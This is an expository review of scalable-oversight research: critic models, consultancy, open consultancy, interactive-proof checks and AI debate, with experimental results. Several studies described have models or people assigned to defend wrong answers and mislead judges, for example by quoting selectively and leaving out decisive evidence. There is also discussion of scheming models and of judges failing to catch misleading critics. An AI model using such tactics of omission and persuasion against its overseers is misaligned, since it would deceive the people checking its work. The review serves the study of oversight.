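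In the experiment that came closest to measuring verdicts, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless." When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the example again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, though flagging answers for a second look is useful in itself.

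McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, but they didn't test this by training a new model on the improved labels. They pointed out that catching more bugs might not help, because a critic that consistently makes the same mistake can add a new bias to the labels. A critic that always objects to a harmless programming style would teach the proposer to avoid that style. That wouldn't matter much, but the proposer could also learn to avoid a correct method that the critic misunderstands.

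### What people do with newer critics

Critics have improved since then, although the studies use different tasks and so can't be compared directly. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested models on real code changes, and the best system's F1 score for finding the problems was only 19%. Many of its false alarms came from misunderstanding the surrounding code or not knowing the project's conventions. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements human reviewers had suggested, and about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

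Results on scientific papers are much better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists graded individual criticisms of papers in *Nature*-family journals. The criticisms from the best-rated human reviewer of each paper were correct 92.3% of the time. Those from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro raised more significant issues but were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often, so a judge would still have to discard about one in six of them.

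People don't seem very good at this discarding. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 quality issues in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. The developers worked alone, with a ChatGPT review, or with a review that listed every planted issue and that the researchers presented as automated.

Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. The typical review with ChatGPT's help found half of the planted issues, the same as without it. ChatGPT's own reviews had found 42% on average, so the developers added little to them. They mostly looked at the lines ChatGPT had commented on, and together the assisted reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the unassisted ones. The developers also saved no time, even with the complete list, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

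The critique here seems to have replaced the developers' own search instead of adding to it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing it only after reviewers have submitted their own comments, but developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that showed an AI review first with one that gave help on request at the company WirelessCar. Developers generally preferred seeing the AI's review first, though it depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference is a measure of convenience, not of how many bugs they caught.

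Sharing one critique among several judges may also make them less independent. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Ratings of one paper can't establish much, but if judges' ratings do converge like this, a majority vote among them will correct fewer errors.

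But reviewers can disregard a critique. The AI conference AAAI-26 provided AI reviews alongside human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed those who took part. Participants rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, but only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. About half thought it had missed points a human reviewer would likely have caught.

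A critique's content may matter more than its persuasiveness. Jain and colleagues found that fact-checkers did best with evidence alone. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from 61.5% without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right (to between 84% and 86%), but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong. This suggests that a critic should quote the faulty line and give an input that breaks it, and perhaps leave out the overall verdict.

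A good explanation can at least save time on narrow tasks. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used models at a company to check warnings from conventional bug-finding software and filter out the false ones. With the models' explanations, people needed about 3 minutes per warning instead of about 10.

### A weaker model as the judge

The judges in all these studies were people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether critiques help a weaker model judge a stronger one when both see the whole problem. It used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. In each of five pairings, one strong model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the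 judge.

The judge read one of four things: the answer alone, the answer with the critic's opening statement (critique-assisted labeling), the answer with the proposer's defense of it (open consultancy), or a full exchange in which the proposer and critic also respond to each other. Elasky and colleagues call the full exchange "debate," although the critic is free to agree.

The accuracies below are calculated from the reported error counts. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the code, when it reached a correct verdict.

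| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Proposer right | Judge, answer only | Critic alone | Judge with critique | Judge checks, without → with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 78% | 89% | 89% | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 76% | 91% | 91% | 78% → 100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 63% | 78% | 80% | 98% → 100% |
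| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 83% | 80% | 82% | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 75% | 76% | 77% | 61% → 25% |

The critique helped a lot in the first three pairings. Elasky and colleagues mainly report macro-F1, which the critique raised by 18.5, 17.7 and 14.0 points compared with the answer alone. The full exchange raised it by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points compared with consultancy. The changes in the last two pairings were small enough to be chance. Plain accuracy shows the same pattern.

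Most of the improvement over consultancy came from fewer false acceptances. As a share of all answers, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three successful pairings, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted about a third of the wrong answers, down from about 60%. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances the more important error in training because they reward faulty reasoning, while false rejections only withhold a reward.

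A critique can also make a judge more lenient. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. Adding the critique cut false rejections from 21.0% of all answers to 0.8%, while false acceptances rose from 16.0% to 19.2%.

### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A strong model that is better at judging answers than at producing them isn't enough, since this was true in all five pairings and the critique didn't help in two of them.

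In one case where the critique helped, the program had to build a tree (a branching diagram of connected points) with a given total of branch sizes. Without a critique, the judge went through the examples from the problem statement, found no error and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the program allowed totals smaller than any tree can have. The judge then tried a tree with three points, worked out that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

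The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The critic correctly identified zero as an input on which the program fails. The judge then falsely stated, in a table of its own, that the program had a special case for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In the last two pairings, as the report's table shows, judges checked far less often once they had a critique to read. These checking rates come from classifications by Claude Opus that no person verified, but a drop from 67% to 16% is probably too large to be due to misclassification.

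The experiment covered only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues describe the two conditions as a well-supported hypothesis, not an established law. Both conditions held in the three successes and failed in the other two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. Both may also just reflect how capable the models are.

These results are also hard to count as a success for the judge because, in every pairing, the judge with a critique scored within about two points of the critic alone. The judge was more accurate than deferring to the proposer, but a developer could have skipped it, used the critic's verdict as the label, and got nearly the same accuracy. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic may not always be trustworthy, particularly if training rewards it for persuading the judge. These critics had no such training, so the experiment doesn't show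 how well the judge would resist a misleading one.

### Better judges, stricter instructions and rebuttals

The critique helps less as the judge improves. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 with the answer alone and stayed at 0.85 with the critique. The critique's advantage fell from 18.5 points to 4.6.

Telling the judge to check more carefully had mixed effects. The original instructions required the judge to trace an example, distrust the proposer's defense of its own code, and find a specific failing input before rejecting an answer. Removing these rules raised the 35B judge's macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.75 when it saw only the answer, but made no difference when it also had the critique. Some judges had apparently invented failing inputs to meet the requirement. In one case, the proposer and critic both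 correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it over a bug that the line just above prevented. With simpler instructions, the full exchange beat consultancy by 7.3 points instead of 14.0, and Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. For gpt-oss-20B, however, the simpler instructions lowered scores in most formats, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable form.

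Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of questions. In the weakest pairing, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, with no gain in macro-F1. For the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's opening and the verdict cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with 6 cents for the full exchange. A single critique is therefore the better choice for labeling answers like these. Elasky and colleagues didn't train on the verdicts, so rebuttals could still be useful for training.

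Their critics missed flaws more often than they invented them. They endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases. They invented objections in less than 2% of cases on the logic puzzles but in 3% to 11% on code. A false rule for a puzzle is easy to test against the examples, but a wrong account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge who can't run it. One critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program and concluded that it failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the trace without it.

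### Auditing a critic before using it

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and judge on a small set of answers whose correctness is known, taken from the kind of work they will actually face. A developer could do this in four steps:

1. Have the judge rule on the answers alone.
2. Have the critic rule on the same answers.
3. Give the judge the critiques and score its verdicts again.
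4. Read a sample of the verdicts to see whether the judge tested the objections or only repeated them.

If the critic is no better than the judge at the first two steps, the critique is unlikely to help. The result of Tufano and colleagues might have been predictable from the same comparison, since the developers in their study found about half of the planted issues alone and ChatGPT found 42%.

The answer key needs checking too, because an objection that looks invented may be right. Elasky and colleagues had models examine BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found problems with the task description or the tests in 57% of them. One task asked for a random date for each day in a range, with both ends included. January 1 to January 10 is ten dates, but the test required nine, so a critic that defended a program returning ten would have been marked wrong.

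The set also can't be too small. With nearly 1,000 problems per pairing, Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect only changes in macro-F1 larger than about 3 to 5 points. With 100 problems, the threshold would be roughly 10 to 15 points, so an audit of that size could easily miss a moderate improvement from the critique.

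## Letting one model argue for its answer

With a consultant instead of a critic, the judge has to bring out an answer's flaws by asking questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced this arrangement as a baseline for debate. In most of their sessions, a person who had read a science-fiction story played the part of the stronger model, and the judge had not read the story. A session went like this:

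1. The judge read a question about the story and two possible answers, and gave each answer a probability.
2. The consultant, who had orders to defend one of the answers, wrote up to 1,500 characters. Up to 500 of these could be quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine.
3. The judge revised the probabilities and either asked for something more or ended the session.
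4. The two continued until the judge stopped. The last probabilities were the verdict.

One session used a story about a Russian spy, Pashkov, who sells weapons to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether he wanted to use them as scapegoats or wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The first answer is right, but the consultant had to argue for the second, and quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge asked what a dishonest person would cite for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' later arrest but dismissed it as unconvincing. The judge then asked for a plot summary, the first and last 500 characters of the story, and evidence of Pashkov's intentions. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, adding that the consultant might be hiding something.

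Pashkov steals an ammunition invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car so that they will get the blame. The consultant included the theft of the invoice but never the sentence in which Pashkov plants it. One of its quotations began just after that sentence.

### How close this is to ordinary use

People already use chatbots in much this way. They ask a question, read the answer and the reasons for it, ask about anything that seems doubtful, and decide whether to believe the answer. For example, an office manager who asks the model why its booking program is correct is using an informal version of consultancy.

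Training on human approval has a similar structure and can also reward an answer that only sounds true. Michael and colleagues therefore describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because their consultant deliberately defends the wrong answer half the time, whereas a chatbot may be right far more often and usually isn't instructed to mislead.

### Who picks the side

Suppose a judge sides with the consultant 90% of the time, whatever the consultant says. If the consultant argues for the right answer in a share *a* of the sessions, then:

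judge's accuracy = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)

Suppose a judge accepts the model's answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. In assigned consultancy, where the model argues for the right answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is 45% + 5% = 50%. In open consultancy with a model that chooses the right answer 85% of the time, it is 76.5% + 1.5% = 78%. The 28-point difference comes entirely from the model choosing the right side more often, not from the judge spotting errors better. The judge would score 85% by always accepting the model's answer. Rejecting answers at random lowers that to 78%, because it discards right answers on 8.5% of questions and catches wrong ones on only 1.5%.

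Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should nevertheless let the model choose which side to argue, even if it might be scheming against them. In this proposal, the model picks a side and writes a justification, and the judge states the probability that this side is right, which becomes the model's reward. After training, the developer asks the model which side it would pick and uses that as the answer, without consulting the judge again.

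Open consultancy works if the truth is easier to argue for. Let *r* be the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after reading the best case for it, and *w* the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after reading the best case for that. If *r* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.6, a judge in assigned consultancy accepts whichever case the consultant presents and scores 50%. In open consultancy, a model that predicts these numbers accurately and maximizes its reward will always argue for the right answer, so the judge scores 100%. If the numbers are reversed, the judge scores 0% in open consultancy and still 50% in assigned consultancy. Roger replies that a developer who knew *w* was higher for a question should flip a coin instead of asking an AI, which is true, but developers often won't know. Requiring *r* to be greater than *w* is the same as requiring a positive agent score difference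 on that question, the measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed.

Roger thinks open consultancy can sometimes beat debate too. Suppose the judge's reactions are very noisy. The persuasiveness of the right case is normally distributed with mean ε and standard deviation σ, and that of the wrong case has mean −ε and the same standard deviation. In a debate, the right side wins with probability Φ(√2 × ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, that is only 56%. A consultant that can't predict the noise always chooses the right side, because doing so gives it the highest average reward. It can also work through a long calculation before committing to an answer. If it were assigned a side, an honest calculation would hurt its case half the time.

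During this training, the judge has to ignore which side the consultant chose. If the consultant is usually right, its choice is good evidence for that side, but a judge who learned to trust every choice could no longer teach the model anything. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each argument as if someone had assigned the side at random.

Akbir Khan objected that how convincing an argument is depends on whether the judge reads it alone or alongside the opposing argument. Khan could write plausible arguments that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who read only one might accept it. A judge who read both would have to compare them. The noise example explicitly assumes that this comparison makes no difference, which removes much of the reason to use debate. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate for very smart AIs, but considered it an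 open empirical question when and on which tasks the difference starts to matter.

### Why experimenters still assign sides

Another commenter on *Open consultancy*, who had worked on the earlier consultancy and debate experiments, defended assigned sides as a way of measuring the judge. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, and two methods of supervision will produce similar scores even if one gives the judge far more information. Starting from even odds makes that difference easier to detect. The commenter would not use assigned sides to answer real questions, and thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

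Assigning sides may be less artificial than it looks. As the commenter pointed out, once a model is fairly reliable, developers may want to concentrate supervision on the cases where it makes mistakes. This would move the chance that the model is arguing for the right answer back toward 50%. Assigning sides also tests the judge against a consultant that is trying to mislead, which matters if training could later produce one.

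Later experiments used the name "open consultancy" for a different procedure. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, as in those of Elasky and colleagues, the model argues for its own answer but the judge makes the final decision, and nobody has trained the model to persuade that judge. Roger noted that the 2024 results don't address whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would do best by arguing for what it believes. Testing this would probably require fine-tuning. Until then, a good score may, as with OpenTrust, reflect only the honesty of current models.

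### Human experts as consultants and debaters

Michael and colleagues used people because they wanted the most skilled advocates available. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and the others were six of the researchers and a master's student. All the participants took turns as judges and advocates. Most people given 45 seconds with the story had got each question wrong, and everyone given unlimited time had got it right. The stories were fictional, so judges could almost never guess the answer from what they already knew.

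In debate, two people each defended a different answer. They wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each had half the consultant's space, so the judge could receive the same amount of text and quotation per round in either format. The experimenters also ran both formats with GPT-4 as the advocate, and the judge was always human.

| Advocate and format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) |
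|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |

With human advocates, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and debates took fewer rounds. The researchers estimate that ambiguous or faulty questions limited the best possible score to about 92.5%, so judges of human debates were not far from that limit. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%), so the difference in accuracy can't be explained by consultants quoting too little. The researchers suggest that a debater's claim is more believable because an opponent who knows the story has had the chance to refute it. A consultant has no opponent and needs to back up more claims with quotations.

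Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if consultants were honest half the time, judges got about 88% right with honest ones. With GPT-4, judges did better when it was dishonest, scoring 87% when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. It lied so badly that judges could often catch it, for example by asking for a summary of the whole story, which sometimes gave the right answer away. When GPT-4 was honest, judges had no lie to catch and remained unsure.

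The judges' confidence was a problem too. Their score for each session was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability they gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50–50 and stops immediately scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24. Even without the penalty for length, the consultancy average would be about −1, no better than a coin flip, although the judges were right 74% of the time. Under this rule, a few confident mistakes can cancel out many correct verdicts.

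### What went wrong

The researchers reviewed every wrong verdict from the sessions with human advocates and tagged the causes, often more than one for each. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, as in the Pashkov session. In the debate on the same question, the opponent quoted the planted invoice, and the judge finished 99% confident in the right answer after three rounds.

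Debate errors had different causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence; in 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side; and in 25%, the judge stopped after a single round. More skilled debaters and more patient judges should reduce these errors, but a more skilled consultant would presumably hide evidence even better, so consultancy may get worse as models improve. Each set of percentages is based on only about 25 wrong verdicts.

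Careful questioning could still expose a wrong argument. In another session, the consultant claimed that the main benefit of becoming a "changeling," a person whose body is altered for life on another planet, was superhuman powers. The judge kept asking for the text between the consultant's quotes. When the consultant left out part of it, the judge demanded the rest and learned that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. Another missing passage described a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by becoming one. The judge ended up 90% confident in the right answer, efficient labor and shorter sentences, but only after nine speeches. Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical.

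In feedback sessions, participants concluded that asking the consultant for evidence supporting the other answer often didn't help, because a dishonest consultant could say there was none. They recommended asking for specific lines around existing quotations, or describing how the story would go if the other answer were right and making the consultant disprove it.

The statistical evidence for human debate's advantage is fairly weak (*p* = 0.04, and 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The researchers added consultancy several months into the project, when participants had already practiced debate a lot. The evidence that better advocates help debate and hurt consultancy comes from comparing people with GPT-4, whose honesty training may have made it a poor liar regardless of its skill. Because the story was hidden, the experiment tested an information gap, and genuine quotations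 could settle disputes.

Later studies with human judges also found little benefit from consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% after an AI consultancy, and from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. Consultancy also made some judges more confident in their wrong answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly found that consultancy raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

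### Accepting an answer only after it passes checks

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) keep the single consultant but limit its influence on the verdict. They borrow from interactive proofs, computer science procedures in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The judge may ask for any explanation but gives credit only for passed checks, and each check must have a known upper limit on its chance of passing if the claim is false.

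Suppose a model proposes a conference schedule that it claims has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists every requirement, for example that sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. The organizer then draws requirements at random and checks the relevant entries against the original records. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a problem, regardless of the model's argument.

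People make mistakes when checking, so the limit has to allow for them. Let *q* be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the judge does the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most:

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The judge keeps an evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*, and if a check fails, the judge rejects the claim immediately. The judge accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest allowed risk of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if time runs out first.

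With δ = 0.05, the value has to reach 20. If the claim is false, the next check multiplies the value by 1/*q̄* with a probability of at most *q̄*, and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the value can't grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the judge has asked.

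A true claim can also be rejected if the model gives an unusable reply or the judge makes a mistake. If each reply is usable with probability at least *a* and the session needs *n* checks, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least (*ac*)ⁿ. More checks therefore protect against false claims but lower the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting true ones.

### A case that works and one that doesn't

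In one of the paper's examples, a model multiplies two 20 × 20 matrices (square tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, and gives *C* as the result. The judge picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones and uses an exact calculator to check whether *A*(*Bt*) equals *Ct*. If *C* is wrong, this check misses the error at most half the time, so *q* = 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the judge does each check correctly just over 99% of the time and that the model gives a usable reply 99% of the time. The evidence value is about 15 after four passes and about 31 after five, so the judge accepts after the fifth. The chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3%, and the chance of accepting a right one is at least 91.1%. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact check, but under the paper's assumptions the judge would do it correctly only 93.8% of the time. The false acceptance rate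 could then be as high as 6.2%, above the 5% target. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would also meet the target.

The schedule is much less favorable. With 100 requirements and a judge who does each check correctly 90% of the time, a pass is such weak evidence that the organizer needs 332 of them, which is more work than going through all 100 requirements once. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule would then be practically zero, because one mistaken failure rejects it. If the organizer draws at random in only one round out of five and otherwise follows up on the conversation, the number of passes needed rises to 1,663, because questions that the consultant may have steered don't count on their own.

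Judges have a similar problem when the story is hidden from them. Some of the judges in the 2023 experiment asked for passages at random, but one random 500-character excerpt, about 1.8% of an average story, would almost certainly have missed the sentence about the planted invoice.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) find a related limit in *How to Avoid Debate*. They ask whether one untrusted model can prove the result of a long computation that relies on many human judgments to a verifier who consults a person only a few times. They show that it can if changing a small share ε of the judgments would not change the result, and the verifier then needs a number of judgments roughly proportional to 1/ε. Other researchers had already proved that no method works for every computation. A long contract that one bad clause would ruin doesn't meet the condition, because a single judgment can change the result.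 Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This wouldn't save much work for a contract with 100 clauses, because changing about 0.5% of the answers is enough to reverse the majority on one clause.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee applies only to claims that are definitely true or false and whose errors can all be exposed by checks. They exclude contested judgments and claims about what a program does on every input. The manager could therefore use the method to check that one day's bookings don't overlap, but not to accept the booking program itself. The records also have to be right, and if the model revises its answer, the judge has to start again.

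The limit on the judge's mistakes is probably the hardest to justify. It has to hold in every round and against every reply, including true replies that the model has worded to be hard to check. A trial in which people got 99% of the checks right on average wouldn't establish this, because they could still make mistakes much more often when they were tired or a reply was confusing. The figures in the matrix example are assumptions, and no person has tested the procedure.

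The paper's simulations used a model as the judge and left out the random checks and the evidence threshold, so they don't test the guarantee. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the right answer but was instructed to defend a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the wrong answer 12 times, or 18 times when Sonnet was also told that the judge was a smaller model. That difference could be due to chance. When Sonnet gave its own answers to 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones.

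## Having two models argue against each other

When a consultant leaves out the decisive passage, the judge can learn of it only by asking questions. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same text has a reason to quote that passage. The two debaters are usually copies of the same model. They exchange short arguments for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge picks an answer.

### Choices in setting up a debate

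Assigning sides guarantees that the judge hears a case for each answer, but it also forces one debater to defend something false, which a model trained to be honest may do badly. Open debate is more natural for real questions. One model, the protagonist, defends the answer it would have given anyway, and its opponent has to defend the alternative. If the opponent may also agree, the debate becomes more like a critique. One commenter told Elasky and colleagues, whose critic was allowed to agree, that they had built a grader with extra steps and that oversight research should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version wasn't adversarial.

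If the debaters take turns, whoever speaks last can make a claim that nobody answers. If they write simultaneously, neither has this advantage, but each can reply only to what the other wrote in the previous round. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two formats.

Judge models may also favor an answer because it comes first or second. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had the judge rule on each debate twice, once with each debater first. Kenton and colleagues found that this bias was often stronger in debate than in other formats, but that using both orders didn't change average accuracy. They recommend randomizing the order instead, which requires half as many verdicts. The order has to vary because, if the right answer always came first, a judge that favored the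 first speaker would look accurate.

A debater can invent a passage when the judge can't see the source text. Khan and colleagues therefore used a program that searched the text for each quotation and marked it verified if it matched exactly. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. But a genuine quotation can still mislead, as the Pashkov session showed.

Letting the judge check a few facts can make its rulings worse. Suppose the office manager can ask a programmer to verify one statement from a debate about the booking program. The program's defender says it never accepts overlapping requests. The manager confirms this and sides with the defender, although the dispute was about whether the program accepts as many requests as possible. Checks can also hurt the honest side. If the checker answers "no" whenever a source doesn't mention some detail, the judge may mistake a harmless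 addition for a lie. The checker therefore needs a separate answer for claims that the source doesn't address, and the judge should use its checks on claims that would decide the question.

Extra rounds let each side rebut the other, but researchers have found little benefit from them. Kenton and colleagues got about the same accuracy from one round as from three. They report that Khan and colleagues saw no gain from more rounds either, and suggest that the debaters could settle the questions in their opening statements. In tests by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals also added almost nothing.

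Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per round because model judges tend to favor longer arguments. They gave a consultant 300 so that the judge read the same amount in both formats. In their 2026 work on training, Kenton and colleagues point out that such limits can leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

### When only the debaters have read the text

The first results were discouraging. In two experiments that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, people debated questions about the QuALITY stories in front of human judges. Kenton and colleagues recount that neither one round of arguments nor two made the judges significantly more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues got good results with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4.

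Khan and colleagues were the first of these groups to get clearly better verdicts from debates between models. For each story, they used questions that everyone with unlimited reading time had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could read the story, while the judges, either models or people, could not. In the final test, 21 people judged 47 questions each.

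| Judge | Unaided | Assigned consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Judges did much better with debate than with consultancy or no help. The model judge, at least, did no better with debate than with direct access to the story, so a developer who trusted the debaters' model would probably have done better by just asking it. The result is more relevant to a developer who doesn't trust the model.

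Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters after each round. This surprised the researchers, since questions should let a judge steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear. The judges were also somewhat underconfident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. A developer could keep those verdicts and send the other questions to someone who has time to read the story.

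### What happens as the models become more persuasive

Better debaters could help the judge by making true arguments clearer, or mislead the judge by making false ones more convincing. To test this, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill from four models. They made some of them more persuasive without needing an answer key, using best-of-n, in which a debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge.

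The debaters then played a tournament, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ beats one with rating *E*₂ with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The difference between the two ratings predicts the judge's accuracy when a model debates a copy of itself, because the judge is correct exactly when the copy defending the right answer wins. The predicted accuracy is 50% if the ratings are equal, 64% if the rating for right answers is 100 points higher, and 76% if it is 200 points higher.

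Debaters did better when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. In debates between copies of the same model on a separate set of questions, more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts. The pattern held for other judge models, including ones that had played no part in selecting the arguments.

With consultants, selecting better arguments instead lowered the judge's accuracy. Suppose selection raises a consultant's success rate from 80% to 85% when it defends the right answer, and from 40% to 60% when it defends the wrong one. The judge is then correct 85% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, so if the two cases are equally common, its overall accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so selection mostly improved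 their defense of wrong ones.

This is the best evidence so far that debate could improve along with the models. It comes from models trained to be honest, though, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. The verified quotations may also explain much of the result. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of Khan and colleagues' own tests, judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had argued its case weakly, usually because it had picked poor quotations. Both findings suggest that the debaters helped mainly by finding the right passage, which they couldn't do for a math problem because there is no such passage.

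### When the judge sees everything too

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with nine sets of two-choice questions, using 128 questions from each. In three sets, only the debaters had the relevant article. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of those six covered math, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and the last combined text and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four models served as judges, though only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images.

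Debate gave more accurate verdicts than assigned consultancy on all three types of task. The comparison with the unaided baseline was much less favorable:

| Judge | Hidden article | Nothing hidden, text only | Nothing hidden, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) | – |
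| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse | No clear difference (*p* = 0.11) |

Assigned consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. On the text questions with nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than without one (*p* = 0.037), and one such result among several comparisons could easily be chance. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges because both are weaker than the debaters but not too weak. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. Even on questions about an article hidden from the judges, every judge did better when allowed to read the article than when given a debate about it.

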